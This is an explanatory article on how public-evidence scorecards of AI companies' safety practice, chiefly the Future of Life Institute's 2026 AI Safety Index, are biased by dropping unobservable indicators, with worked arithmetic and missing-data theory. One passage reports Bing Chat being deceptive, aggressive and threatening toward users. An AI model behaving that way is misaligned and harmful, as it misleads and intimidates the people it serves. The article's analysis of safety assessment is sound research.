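# Bias from measuring only what can be observed in assessments of AI safety practice

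## What do assessments of AI safety practice measure, and what do they leave out?

Several organisations outside the AI industry rate how carefully AI companies manage the risks of the systems they build. They usually use a scorecard that gives each company a number or letter for its conduct on a list of topics, such as whether it lets independent experts test a model before release. Policymakers, researchers and journalists use the results to compare companies that describe their own safety work in very different terms.

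The people who compile AI safety scorecards seldom see inside the companies they rate. Their ratings are public-evidence assessments, based mainly on published material such as technical reports, policy papers, research articles and press coverage, and sometimes on a questionnaire. Much safety work, and much neglect of it, leaves no public trace. Assessors therefore tend to score the practices on which they can compare companies and leave out many of the rest. This avoids guesswork, but the score then covers only a selected part of a company's conduct, which may be better or worse than the whole.

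One example of this method is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth in the series, was published in July and rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

### How a scorecard is built

An indicator is one practice or outcome on which an assessment scores every company. The Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, and the institute's researchers compile evidence for each of the 333 combinations before anyone awards a grade.

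A blank is an empty cell in that grid, where a company has no value for one indicator. A dropped indicator is a column that the assessor leaves out for every company because comparable evidence is lacking. Both arise from unobserved practice, meaning a company's safety work, or lack of it, that the assessor has no evidence to score. Readers who open the published evidence can find the blanks, but a dropped indicator does not appear on the scorecard unless the assessor mentions it.

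The 2026 evidence has obvious gaps. One indicator covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. On biological and chemical risk, the entries for the Anthropic and OpenAI models list the tests, the number of experts involved, the model versions tested and the company's reasoning for its conclusion. The entry for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral is "Not Mentioned".

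Researchers at the Future of Life Institute base the Index on public material and a company survey. The public material includes system cards (the technical reports that companies issue with a new model), policies, interviews, testimony to legislatures, test results and investigative journalism. On April 20, 2026, the researchers sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey focused on topics about which companies volunteer little, and five answered. The institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official accounts are truthful, so the Index can contain false information as well as gaps.

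Seven independent reviewers, mostly academics in machine learning and AI governance, then graded the companies. Each reviewer read the evidence for a domain and gave every company one letter grade for that domain, rather than scoring the 37 indicators separately. Reviewers gave more weight to the indicators they thought most important. Not every reviewer graded every domain. The letters convert to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. A composite score is a single number or grade, like this overall score, that averages or weights a company's results on many indicators.

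The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), printed its domain scores as numbers, so the arithmetic is easy to follow. Anthropic scored 2.67 for risk assessment, 2.83 for current harms, 1.67 for safety frameworks, 1.57 for existential safety strategy, 2.42 for governance and accountability, and 1.63 for transparency and communication. Its overall score was:

(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 2.13

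The Index weights its domains equally, so an indicator in a domain with few indicators can count for more than one in a domain with many. In the 2026 edition, the safety frameworks domain has four indicators and the information sharing domain has ten. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators within a domain equally, each framework indicator would carry 1/24 of the overall score (about 4.2%) and each information-sharing indicator 1/60 (about 1.7%). The reviewers may have weighted them differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much any one indicator counted. They can only estimate how adding or removing an indicator would change the published scores, and they have to assume weights to do so.

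The overall results for Summer 2026 were:

| Company | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

In this table, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart, so almost any change in what the Index covers could reverse their order. Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta is much harder to overturn. The letter grades obscure some of these differences. A company appears to receive the highest letter whose value its score reaches, and OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+.

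### What the indicators record

The 37 indicators relate to a company's actual practices in different ways, and the meaning of missing evidence varies between them.

Four of them are benchmarks, standard sets of tests that outsiders can run on a company's model even if the company publishes nothing about its own practice. A company's result is blank when nobody has run the test on its model. In 2024, for example, the Future of Life Institute found no results for xAI or Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) on AIR-Bench, a benchmark of how models respond to harmful requests.

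Most of the ten information-sharing indicators measure disclosure itself. A company earns credit for publishing its system prompt (the standing instructions that its model receives before a user types anything), for describing how it intends the model to behave, for signing the European Union's code of practice, or for answering the institute's survey. If a company has published no system prompt, that counts as a finding rather than missing data, and unpublished work could not change it.

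Indicators of practice, such as dangerous capability evaluations and the monitoring of models used by a company's own staff, are hard to assess because what a company publishes is only indirect evidence of what it does. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks the same from outside as one that does not test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, because companies control what they disclose, it finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy or implementation.

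Some indicators measure both practice and disclosure. The risk assessment domain is meant to cover assessments that companies have carried out, rather than promises. Yet one of its six indicators concerns elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do, and the institute's definition of it is based on how openly a company discloses its elicitation strategy. A company with excellent elicitation and a terse system card would score badly. The grade therefore partly reflects how much a company discloses, which may be fair, since outsiders cannot rely on a test whose method they do not know.

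In the governance domain, the weaker companies' grades depended largely on missing evidence, which reviewers interpreted in different ways. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that there were also no reports of whistleblowers or of retaliation against them. The institute commented that the absence of such reports does not demonstrate robust accountability.

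### Where the selection happens

The Future of Life Institute does most of the selection before any reviewer sees the evidence, when it decides which indicators to use. In 2024 it chose them for relevance and comparability. To meet the comparability criterion, it chose indicators that showed meaningful differences between companies and omitted precautions for which it lacked conclusive evidence of such differences. A practice can fail this test either because outsiders don't know what the companies do or because the companies are known to do much the same thing.

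The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025) named five criteria for indicators. Indicators should reveal substantive differences in companies' priorities, favour measures in place over stated commitments, have a clear definition, and reward exceptional practice while keeping adequate standards. The remaining criterion, "information availability", required enough public evidence for an evaluation. This is the plainest statement in the series that what the Index counts partly depends on what the public can see.

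By 2026 the Future of Life Institute had moved the point to its limitations section, where it wrote that it had designed the indicators around the limits on transparency. Its main example is security. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The institute states that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. The cybersecurity entries in the grading sheets mostly report how well a model performs at hacking tasks, which a company could measure very carefully while guarding its own servers badly. The reviewers did give Google DeepMind some credit for the security levels set out in its safety framework, so the Index covers written security plans but not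 spending or results.

The same section acknowledges that focusing on practices that leave documents may undervalue safety culture, the everyday habits and attitudes that determine whether staff raise concerns and whether anyone listens. One indicator comes close to measuring this by examining a company's reporting culture through its leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents. Such a measure depends on problems becoming public. An assessor would find few incidents at a company where staff raise problems early and managers fix them, but might also find few at a company where staff are afraid to speak up.

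An indicator that stays on the list can also be narrowed to what is observable. AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and the risks of that period differ from those of public release. The institute restricted its indicator on dangerous capability evaluations to external deployments because, it said, there is too little transparency about internal ones. The indicator therefore covers less than its title suggests. Other parts of the Index fill some of this gap. A separate indicator covers monitoring and control during internal use, and three survey questions deal with internal deployment. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external evaluations related to internal deployment, and it reported that external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

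Comparable evidence can run out because public results go out of date, as well as because of secrecy. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, removed two indicators of robustness, the ability of a model to withstand attempts to make it misbehave. One drew on a red-teaming challenge run with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which participants attacked AI agents, and the other on a security evaluation by the technology company Cisco. Both were one-off exercises with no replicable protocol for testing newly released models. The index replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which could be run on the latest models.

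These omissions can bias scores up or down, depending on what is missing and which company is being scored. Leaving out the security of weights makes the score too low for a company that protects them well and too high for one that does not. On harms, the institute expects its Index to score companies too high, because benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate real harm. Effects such as psychological damage to users or the concentration of power are hard to measure and to attribute.

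Values also shape the list. Existential safety, meaning a company's readiness to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities, makes up a sixth of every overall score, although the institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not address it explicitly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of its panel share that concern. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights and came last, complained to Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. It argued that its business customers can build in the safety controls their own setting requires. Mistral has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the limit it points to is real. The grid rates developers, so it leaves out safeguards that customers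 add afterwards.

### Which indicators went after 2024

The largest change to the list came between the first two editions, when the number of indicators fell from 42 to 33. The two lists do not support the idea that the missing indicators were dropped for lack of evidence.

Much of the fall in the number of indicators came from reorganisation. Eight indicators on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, became four when the institute adopted the structure of another assessor, SaferAI. One indicator on company structure and mandate replaced separate ones on the board, the leadership and the mission statement. Testimony to policymakers and leaders' public statements about catastrophic risk were largely merged into one indicator on communicating extreme risks. Two robustness tests replaced the two jailbreaking leaderboards of 2024,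 and were themselves dropped the following winter. The single indicator on whistleblowing, however, was expanded to three.

Other indicators had no close successor or only a partial one in Summer 2025. The table lists eight of them and, for each, the number of companies for which the 2024 grading sheets contained evidence.

| Indicator in 2024 | Companies with evidence, out of six | What followed |
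|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | 6 | None |
| Compliance with public commitments | 6 | None in Summer 2025 |
| Carbon offsets | 5, and one unclear | None |
| Data crawling | 5 | None |
| Military and intelligence applications | 4 | None until Summer 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index score | 4 | None |
| Risk assessments before development | 4 | None |
| Researchers' access after release | 4 | Partly covered under support for external research |

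A few more titles disappeared, including those on companies' capability goals and partnerships, though it is harder to say how much of their content remains elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute said it had updated and improved the 2025 indicators to reflect evolving deployment practices and safety norms, but it did not explain individual removals in its methodology chapter. Lack of evidence cannot have been the general rule for removing indicators. The institute dropped the indicator on terms of service although it had information on all six companies, and it kept AIR-Bench and human uplift trials (experiments that measure how much a model helps people to do harm) although each lacked results for two of the six.

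Other explanations fit some of the cases better. The column on terms of service may have been removed because it did little to distinguish the companies. All six offered their services "as is" and disclaimed warranties of quality, and the 2025 criteria favoured indicators that reveal differences. Carbon offsets and web crawling may have seemed remote from the risks that most concern the institute. Both explanations are conjectures, and a column removed for either reason is not a dropped indicator in the sense defined above, because it was not removed for lack of comparable evidence.

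Military use is the most telling example. The 2024 sheets described the military and intelligence ties of four companies in some detail. Neither 2025 edition of the Index had a separate indicator for these ties, although the companies' dealings with armed forces continued. The indicator returned in Summer 2026 as one of two additions, by which time the institute was describing an industry-wide turn towards military work.

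Security looks more like a true case of missing evidence. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 survey opened with a section on cybersecurity, which asked, among other things, how many security experts each company employed, what it spent on outside attempts to break into its systems, and whether changes to the deployment of large models needed more than one person's approval. None of the 42 indicators covered these matters, and the scorecard alone did not show that the questions had been asked. Only two of the six companies engaged with the survey's targeted questions, so the institute could hardly have compared all six.

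Changes to the list of indicators also complicate comparisons over time. Zhipu AI's overall score fell from 1.11 in 2024 to 0.62 in Summer 2025, but the Future of Life Institute had changed both the indicators and the panel's membership in between, so the two scores alone do not show how much of the fall was due to anything the company did. Later editions are easier to compare. The institute carried over all but two indicators that winter (32 of 34 according to its text, but 31 of 33 according to its published lists), and the 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two.

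### Other assessments

Several other assessments are similar to FLI's Index. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their models. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks, but it has not been maintained since September 2025. Researchers have also scored companies' public conduct against their voluntary commitments to the White House.

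These scorecards share sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that each is right than it would be if they were independent. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and the evidence SaferAI had gathered for its safety frameworks domain, although its own panel did the scoring. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research in its existential safety domain. In 2024 it had used the Transparency Index's results as an indicator. The assessors also read many of the same system cards and policies. If a company does something that appears in none of those documents, all of the scorecards are likely to miss it.

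## How does leaving out an indicator change a company's score?

Leaving out an indicator can raise or lower a company's score. The size of the change depends on how much weight the missing practice deserved and how much the company's unseen work differs from the work assessors can see.

### The error in one company's score

Suppose that a complete assessment would give unobserved practice a share w of the total weight, which leaves 1 − w for everything the assessor can observe. Let s be a company's average score on the observed indicators, and u the score that its unobserved practice would earn if someone could examine it. Then:

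full score = (1 − w)s + wu

An assessor who drops the unobserved practice publishes s instead. The error is the published score minus the full score:

error = s − [(1 − w)s + wu] = w(s − u)

A positive error means the published score is too high. The error is zero only if the missing practice deserved no weight or the company does exactly as well on it as on everything else.

The AI Safety Index, for example, does not score the security of model weights. Suppose security deserved a seventh domain, equal to the other six, so that w = 1/7, and let s be Anthropic's published score of 2.66. If Anthropic's security merited a D (1.0), the published score is too high by (2.66 − 1.0)/7 = 0.24, and the full score is 2.42. If it merited a B+ (3.3), the published score is too low by 0.09, and the full score of 2.75 would lift Anthropic from a C+ to a B-. Choosing w requires a judgement about how important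 security is, so two people who agreed on how good Anthropic's security is could still disagree about the size of the error.

The formula applies to ordinary arithmetic averages, in which a strong result on one indicator fully makes up for a weak one on another. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) notes in the guide to its spreadsheet tool for composite indicators that a geometric average, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, rewards balanced profiles instead. Combining 2.66 with a D for security in this way would give 2.31 rather than 2.42. This may be closer to how safety works, since good documentation does little to help once someone has stolen the model. However, a single F, which counts as zero, would make the whole score zero.

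### What dropping an indicator assumes

If the assessor fills the gap with the company's own average, so that u = s, the full score is (1 − w)s + ws = s. The company gets the same score if the assessor drops the indicator. An assessor who drops an indicator to avoid guessing is therefore still assuming that every company does as well on it as it does on average on the observed ones.

The JRC makes the same point and calls leaving blanks unfilled "shadow imputation". Its guide describes composite indicators built in layers, where indicators form groups and the groups form the final score. Leaving an indicator blank has the same effect as giving it the average of its group, or the average of the next layer up if the whole group is missing.

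In a layered index, the score implied for a missing indicator depends on which domain it would have belonged to. Anthropic has a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety in the AI Safety Index, so leaving out an indicator treats Anthropic's unseen work on it as worth about a B+ if it belonged to the first domain and about a D+ if it belonged to the second. This is only approximate, because the index's reviewers grade whole domains by judgement and can mark a company down for gaps they notice. They are less likely to notice a gap when the indicator is missing for every company.

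The Future of Life Institute had no results for Meta's model, Muse Spark, on any of the four safety benchmarks in the current harms domain. The reviewers gave Meta a D- based on five other indicators, including privacy and safety incidents. Unless they allowed for the missing results, they in effect guessed that Muse Spark would also have earned a D- on the benchmarks. That guess could be far off, because benchmark results do not reliably match a company's performance in other areas. For example, Alibaba Cloud received an F for risk assessment, but its model had the highest average score on HELM Safety, a Stanford University benchmark, at 0.98 out of 1.

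Some index-makers limit this error by requiring a minimum amount of data. The JRC's *Step 3* (2019), a set of slides on outliers and missing values, gives the rules of the 2019 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries. A country needed data on at least two-thirds of the indicators in each half of the index. If the indicators are weighted equally, at most a third of either half could be blank, so the error in that half could be at most a third of the gap between s and u. This rule doesn't limit the error from dropped indicators, because they aren't included in the count. The index's rules also required dropping any indicator that had data from fewer than roughly 75 of its 129 countries.

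### The error in a comparison

Most readers use a scorecard to compare companies. For companies A and B, the error in A's lead over B is the difference between their two errors:

error in the lead = w[(sA − uA) − (sB − uB)]

If the gap between observed and unobserved practices is the same at two companies, the errors cancel when their scores are compared. For example, if both do half a grade point worse on unobserved practices, both published scores are too high but the difference between them is correct. A scorecard can therefore overrate a whole industry and still rank its companies correctly.

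The ranking is wrong when B's advantage on unobserved practice outweighs A's published lead. The full lead is (1 − w)(sA − sB) + w(uA − uB), which is negative if:

uB − uA > [(1 − w)/w] × (sA − sB)

With w = 1/7, the multiplier (1 − w)/w is 6, so a company needs a security advantage six times the gap in scores to catch up with a rival. Alibaba Cloud trails Z.ai by 0.01 and would close the gap if its security were 0.06 better. OpenAI trails Anthropic by 0.38 and would need security 2.28 points better. Meta would need an advantage of 4.14 over Google DeepMind, which is almost the full length of the scale. The required advantage shrinks quickly as w grows. If unobserved practice deserved half the weight, the multiplier would be 1, and OpenAI would need an advantage of only 0.38.

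### A test on a domain that reviewers did grade

Nobody outside the companies knows u for practice that is truly unobserved. However, an analyst can treat a graded domain as missing, predict its grade from the other five domains, and compare the prediction with the actual grade. Existential safety is a good candidate because other assessors might well have left it out.

The Future of Life Institute published the 2026 domain results only as letters. The first three columns of figures below use the value of each letter, such as 1.3 for a D+. Those values are slightly too low because the letters appear to be rounded down. For all nine companies, the six values add up to less than six times the published overall score. The last column allows for the rounding by using each company's overall score, O, to give a range for the error in its prediction. If the hidden domain carries one-sixth of the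 weight, then s − u = 1.2(O − u). Anthropic's D+ means a score from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so its prediction was too high by between 1.15 and 1.63.

| Company | Predicted from other five domains | Existential safety grade | Excess of prediction | Range after allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.80 | 1.3 | 1.50 | 1.15 to 1.63 |
| OpenAI | 2.26 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.70 to 1.18 |
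| Google DeepMind | 2.14 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 0.85 to 1.21 |
| Meta | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.74 to 1.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.22 to 1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.20 to 1.04 |
| xAI | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.06 to 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 to 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.44 to 0.40 |

The prediction was too high for at least six of the nine companies. For Anthropic, it was too high by more than a full grade even at the low end of the range. For xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the scores are all so close to zero that the published figures do not show whether the prediction was too high or too low.

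If the index had left out the existential safety domain, Anthropic's overall score would have been between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-, and OpenAI would have had a C+ instead of a C. The Future of Life Institute highlighted that no company scored above a C+, a result that depends on the decision to grade existential safety.

Leaving out the domain would not have changed the order of the top four companies. It raises each of their scores by 0.12 to 0.27, so the gap between any two of them changes by at most about 0.16, and the smallest gap between neighbours is 0.27. Most of the error is shared because the domain is hard for every company. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three strongest companies, which earned their higher grades through research and support for outside researchers.

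The effect depends on which domain is left out. Leaving out information sharing would make most companies look worse than they do now, because the grades predicted from the other domains would be too low for every company except perhaps Meta. Anthropic's other domains average about 2.5, for example, but its grade for information sharing was a B+ (3.3 or more).

Leaving out the current harms domain would raise some companies' scores and lower others', which can change their rankings. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a C- in that domain, far above their other grades, and xAI received an F. Without the domain, Z.ai would score about 0.66 to 0.72, Alibaba Cloud 0.64 to 0.70 and xAI 0.64 to 0.78. xAI would move from seventh place to fifth if its unpublished score for current harms was below about 0.25.

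The test shows that a company's average score can poorly predict its score in a domain left out of that average. It cannot show whether the average is too high or too low for work that companies keep private, because the reviewers graded all six domains mainly on public evidence.

The Future of Life Institute also made the opposite change in the 2026 edition, adding indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms category. Documented harms lowered the grades of some companies that did well on benchmarks, so those grades would probably have been too high without the indicator on incidents.

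### What the remaining score measures

Dropping indicators also changes what a score means, because the remaining indicators count for more. If the dropped indicators cover practices that leave no public trace, the score depends more on documents, policies and benchmark results.

The definitions of the 37 indicators give a rough idea of how far this has gone. The count below includes an indicator if the thing graded is itself a text, a signature or a public statement, so a company can earn credit by issuing one. It leaves out indicators that require the company to do something else, such as test a model, even when the evidence comes from a document.

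| Domain | Indicators | Met by a text, signature or statement | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 1 | Explanation of elicitation methods |
| Current harms | 9 | 0 | None |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4 | All |
| Existential safety | 4 | 2 | Published strategy, published research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 2 | Openness and quality of whistleblowing policy |
| Information sharing | 10 | 9 | All except incident reporting |
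| Total | 37 | 18 | |

Under this rule, a company can meet 18 of the 37 indicators by publishing, signing or stating something. With equal weights within each domain, those 18 make up about 51% of the overall score. Adding the four benchmarks brings the total to 22 indicators and 59% of the score.

Some of these decisions are debatable. Incident reporting and internal monitoring combine promises with conduct, and including them would raise the count from 18 to 20. Safety research is in the count because the Future of Life Institute tallies publications, although nobody can publish a serious paper without doing the research. The 18 indicators still have some value. A published system prompt is useful in itself, and outsiders can hold a company to a detailed safety framework. But the institute saw a gap between leaders' messages and their companies' behaviour, and concluded from it that stated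 commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

A company's score can rise if an assessment leaves out an indicator of conduct but keeps those on written policy. Two of the four governance indicators cover a company's whistleblowing policy, and a third covers its reporting culture and track record. Reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what former staff may say about it, and had suppressed dissent in other ways. Without the indicator on culture and track record, two of the remaining three would concern the written policy, and Meta's grade would probably be higher.

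Leaving out an indicator shifts its weight onto the indicators that remain. Suppose that documents carry a share p of the weight in a complete assessment, and that the dropped practices carry a share w and cannot be met by a document. After those practices are dropped, the documents' share is p/(1 − w). If security and safety culture together deserved a fifth of the weight, documents, which now carry 51%, would carry about 41% in the complete assessment.

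## Why is the evidence missing, and can the gap be ignored?

Assessors sometimes know why evidence about a company's practice is missing, and the reason affects what they can infer. If a benchmark result is missing because the testers ran out of money, the gap doesn't suggest that the model would have done badly, but if the company withheld the result because it disliked it, the model probably did badly.

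### Three kinds of missing data

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what makes a value more or less likely to be missing. For one indicator, let Y be a company's true score and X everything else the assessor has observed about the company. Let R = 1 if the assessor has the score and R = 0 if it is missing.

Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every company has the same chance of a blank:

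P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0)

For example, a university might have only enough money to run a safety benchmark on five of nine companies' models, and choose those five at random. The other four companies' missing scores would be missing completely at random (MCAR).

Scores are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of a blank depends only on things the assessor has observed:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0 | X)

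The university might instead favour models that rank high on a leaderboard. Less capable models would then have more blanks, and they might also be less safe. But the rankings are public, and among models with the same rank, an unsafe one would be no more likely to have a blank than a safe one. Such blanks are missing at random (MAR), even though they can follow a very regular pattern.

Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a blank depends on the score itself, even after allowing for everything observed:

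P(R = 0 | X, Y) ≠ P(R = 0 | X)

Benchmark scores are missing not at random (MNAR) if companies run the benchmark themselves and publish only good results. *Model-based Clustering with Missing Not At Random Data* (2021) calls such values "self-masked". It also covers data in which the chance that a value is missing depends on which hidden group the observation belongs to. For example, leaders of some AI companies may dislike all outside scrutiny, and the same attitude may weaken their safety work. These companies' missing scores would be MNAR even if nobody had decided to hide a particular result.

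### When the gap can be ignored

Rubin showed that analysts can sometimes draw estimates from incomplete data without modelling how the data went missing. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) restates the two standard conditions for this. The data must be missing at random (MAR), and the parameters that describe the thing being measured must be separate from those that describe the missingness. Statisticians call the missingness "ignorable" when both conditions hold, but they still have to use the observed data that explain why values are missing.

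An invented example shows the difference. Suppose there are 100 AI companies, and half have published a safety framework. Tests for dangerous capabilities give good results at 80% of the companies with a framework and 20% of those without one, so the true figure for the industry is 50%. In each row below, 60 companies publish their test results, but their reasons for publishing differ between rows.

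| Who publishes | Type | Good results among those published | After adjusting for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of companies with a framework, 30% of the rest | MAR | 65% | 50% |
| 90% of companies with good results, 30% of those with bad ones | MNAR | 75% | 68% |
| 30% of companies with good results, 90% of those with bad ones | MNAR | 25% | 32% |

The adjustment averages the share of good results in each of the two groups of companies, weighted by the groups' true sizes. It removes all of the error when the data are MAR. When they are MNAR, it removes only part of the error, and the estimate can be too high or too low. An assessor who averages whatever companies publish, without this adjustment, gets the wrong answer in all three rows.

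MAR is harder to satisfy when a scorecard has many indicators. One company may lack benchmark results, another may lack survey answers, and a third may lack both. MAR requires the chance of each pattern of blanks to depend only on the values that remain visible in that pattern. Morikawa and colleagues note that it is hard to think of realistic processes that meet all these requirements at once. One exception is an observer who decides what to look at next, or when to stop, based only on what they have already seen. An auditor with full access to a company could work this way, but a company that chooses which results to publish knows them all, so its choice can depend on the ones it withholds.

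A correct industry average can also hide errors about individual companies. Morikawa and colleagues prove that a condition weaker than MAR is enough for many estimates about a whole population, but they warn that it does not justify filling in individual values. To adapt their example to companies, suppose half of all companies would pass each of three unrelated tests. A third of companies publish all three results, a third publish only the first two, and a third publish only the first. The share that would pass the third test is a half among companies that publish everything, three-quarters among those that publish two results, and a quarter among those that publish one. An analyst who assumed a pass rate of a half for every missing result would be right about the industry as a whole but wrong about both groups that didn't publish the third result. Scorecards are exposed to this error because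 they rank individual companies.

### Reasons for a blank

AI companies leave evidence out for many reasons, and more than one may explain the same gap. The table classifies the main reasons and gives the likely effect on a company's score if the assessor omits the indicator.

| Reason | Type | Likely error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| The company did no work | MNAR | Too high |
| The results were bad | MNAR | Too high |
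| Publication would help attackers or rivals | MNAR if better work contains more secrets | Often too low |
| Lawyers advised silence | MAR if a known lawsuit stops all disclosure; MNAR if only damaging documents stay private | Either way if MAR; too high if MNAR |
| The company works under other disclosure norms | MAR if its country explains the blank | Either way |
| Nobody asked | MCAR if the choice of questions had nothing to do with the companies | Either way |
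| The practice resists measurement | No values for any company | Either way |

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of large gaps in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research and development. The company may not have run such tests, or it may have run them without publishing the results.

Outsiders occasionally learn of a bad result that a company has not explained. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it was sometimes deceptive and aggressive, and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. The public knew about this failure because users had seen it. If Microsoft's testers had found it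 first, outsiders might have had no sign that any evidence was missing.

Security is a reason to conceal the best work when that work is also the most sensitive. A company that has found an effective way to draw dangerous biological knowledge out of a model has more to keep secret than one that asked the model a few simple questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that developers may withhold details of their elicitation because these could help attackers or have commercial value. If so, their public evidence makes their testing look weaker than it is. But security is also a reason to conceal poor work, since a company whose model weights are badly protected would not want potential thieves to know.

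Legal advice could produce either MAR or MNAR blanks. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death suits over chatbots, against companies including OpenAI and Google. If these suits made a company equally silent about its good and bad work, the blanks would be MAR, and an assessor could allow for the suits' effect because they are public. If lawyers held back only the documents that would hurt the company in court, the blanks would be MNAR, and the remaining evidence would be too favourable. How often either happens is unknown.

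Disclosure norms differ between countries. Companies in the United States and Europe are used to voluntary self-governance and public documentation, while Chinese companies work under a mix of national laws, local regulations, technical standards and policy guidance. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain, so that they don't judge Chinese companies by Western assumptions. This treats the missing information as missing at random (MAR), because it assumes that a company's country, which is observed, explains the gaps. The reviewers wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected regulation rather than independent safety leadership, so they seem to have filled some gaps with what Chinese law requires.

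However, country does not fully explain who discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, both below the average of 41, but two American companies, xAI and Midjourney, had the lowest score, 14. The AI Safety Index included only three Chinese companies, and one of them, Z.ai, answered its survey. This leaves little evidence for estimating what a typical silent Chinese company does.

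Some evidence is missing only because nobody asked for it. Five companies, a record for the series, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that their answers had given the public important new information. In 2026 the institute began asking companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each external evaluator. Before that, a blank on these ties didn't necessarily reflect badly on anyone. Once an assessor has asked, a company that doesn't answer has usually chosen not to, so asking can change a blank from missing completely at random (MCAR) to missing not at random (MNAR). That choice may or may not mean the company has something to hide.

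Other practices are hard to measure even with a company's full cooperation. Safety culture is the main example in the AI Safety Index, but technical properties can have the same problem. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers can easily spot a language model that makes openly hostile statements about a social group, and train it to stop. The same model may still associate groups with different traits in subtler ways that tests often miss. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), fairness also depends on the setting, so a measure designed for a hiring tool may make no sense for medical diagnosis. If an indicator is blank for every company, the blanks do not favour any company, but there are also no results from which to estimate the missing ones.

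These biases could cancel out only by luck. Suppose a missing domain should carry a seventh of the weight. If a company's hidden work there is a full grade point worse than its average because it suppressed bad results, its published score is too high by 0.14. If the hidden work is a point better because it is too sensitive to publish, the score is too low by the same amount. The gap between two such companies' scores would be off by 0.29, more than OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in 2026.

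### Drawing the reasons as a graph

Karthika Mohan and Judea Pearl use a missingness graph to show why data are missing. An arrow in the graph means that one variable directly affects another. The graph for the MAR row of the invented example has arrows from "has a framework" to "test result" and "publishes the result". Both of these variables have arrows to what the assessor sees, which is either the true result or a blank.

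The important feature is an absent arrow. Nothing runs from "test result" to "publishes the result", so among companies with a framework, those that publish have the same mix of good and bad results as those that don't. The same is true among companies without one. An analyst can therefore recover the full distribution of results:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | X = x, R = 1) × P(X = x), summed over the values of x

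This adjustment gave the 50% in the table. It works only if some companies in every group publish. If no Chinese company had published its results on an indicator, the formula would have no data for China.

Adding an arrow from "test result" to "publishes the result" makes the data self-masked. The analyst then cannot recover the distribution of test results without further assumptions, such as how much more likely companies are to publish good results than bad ones.

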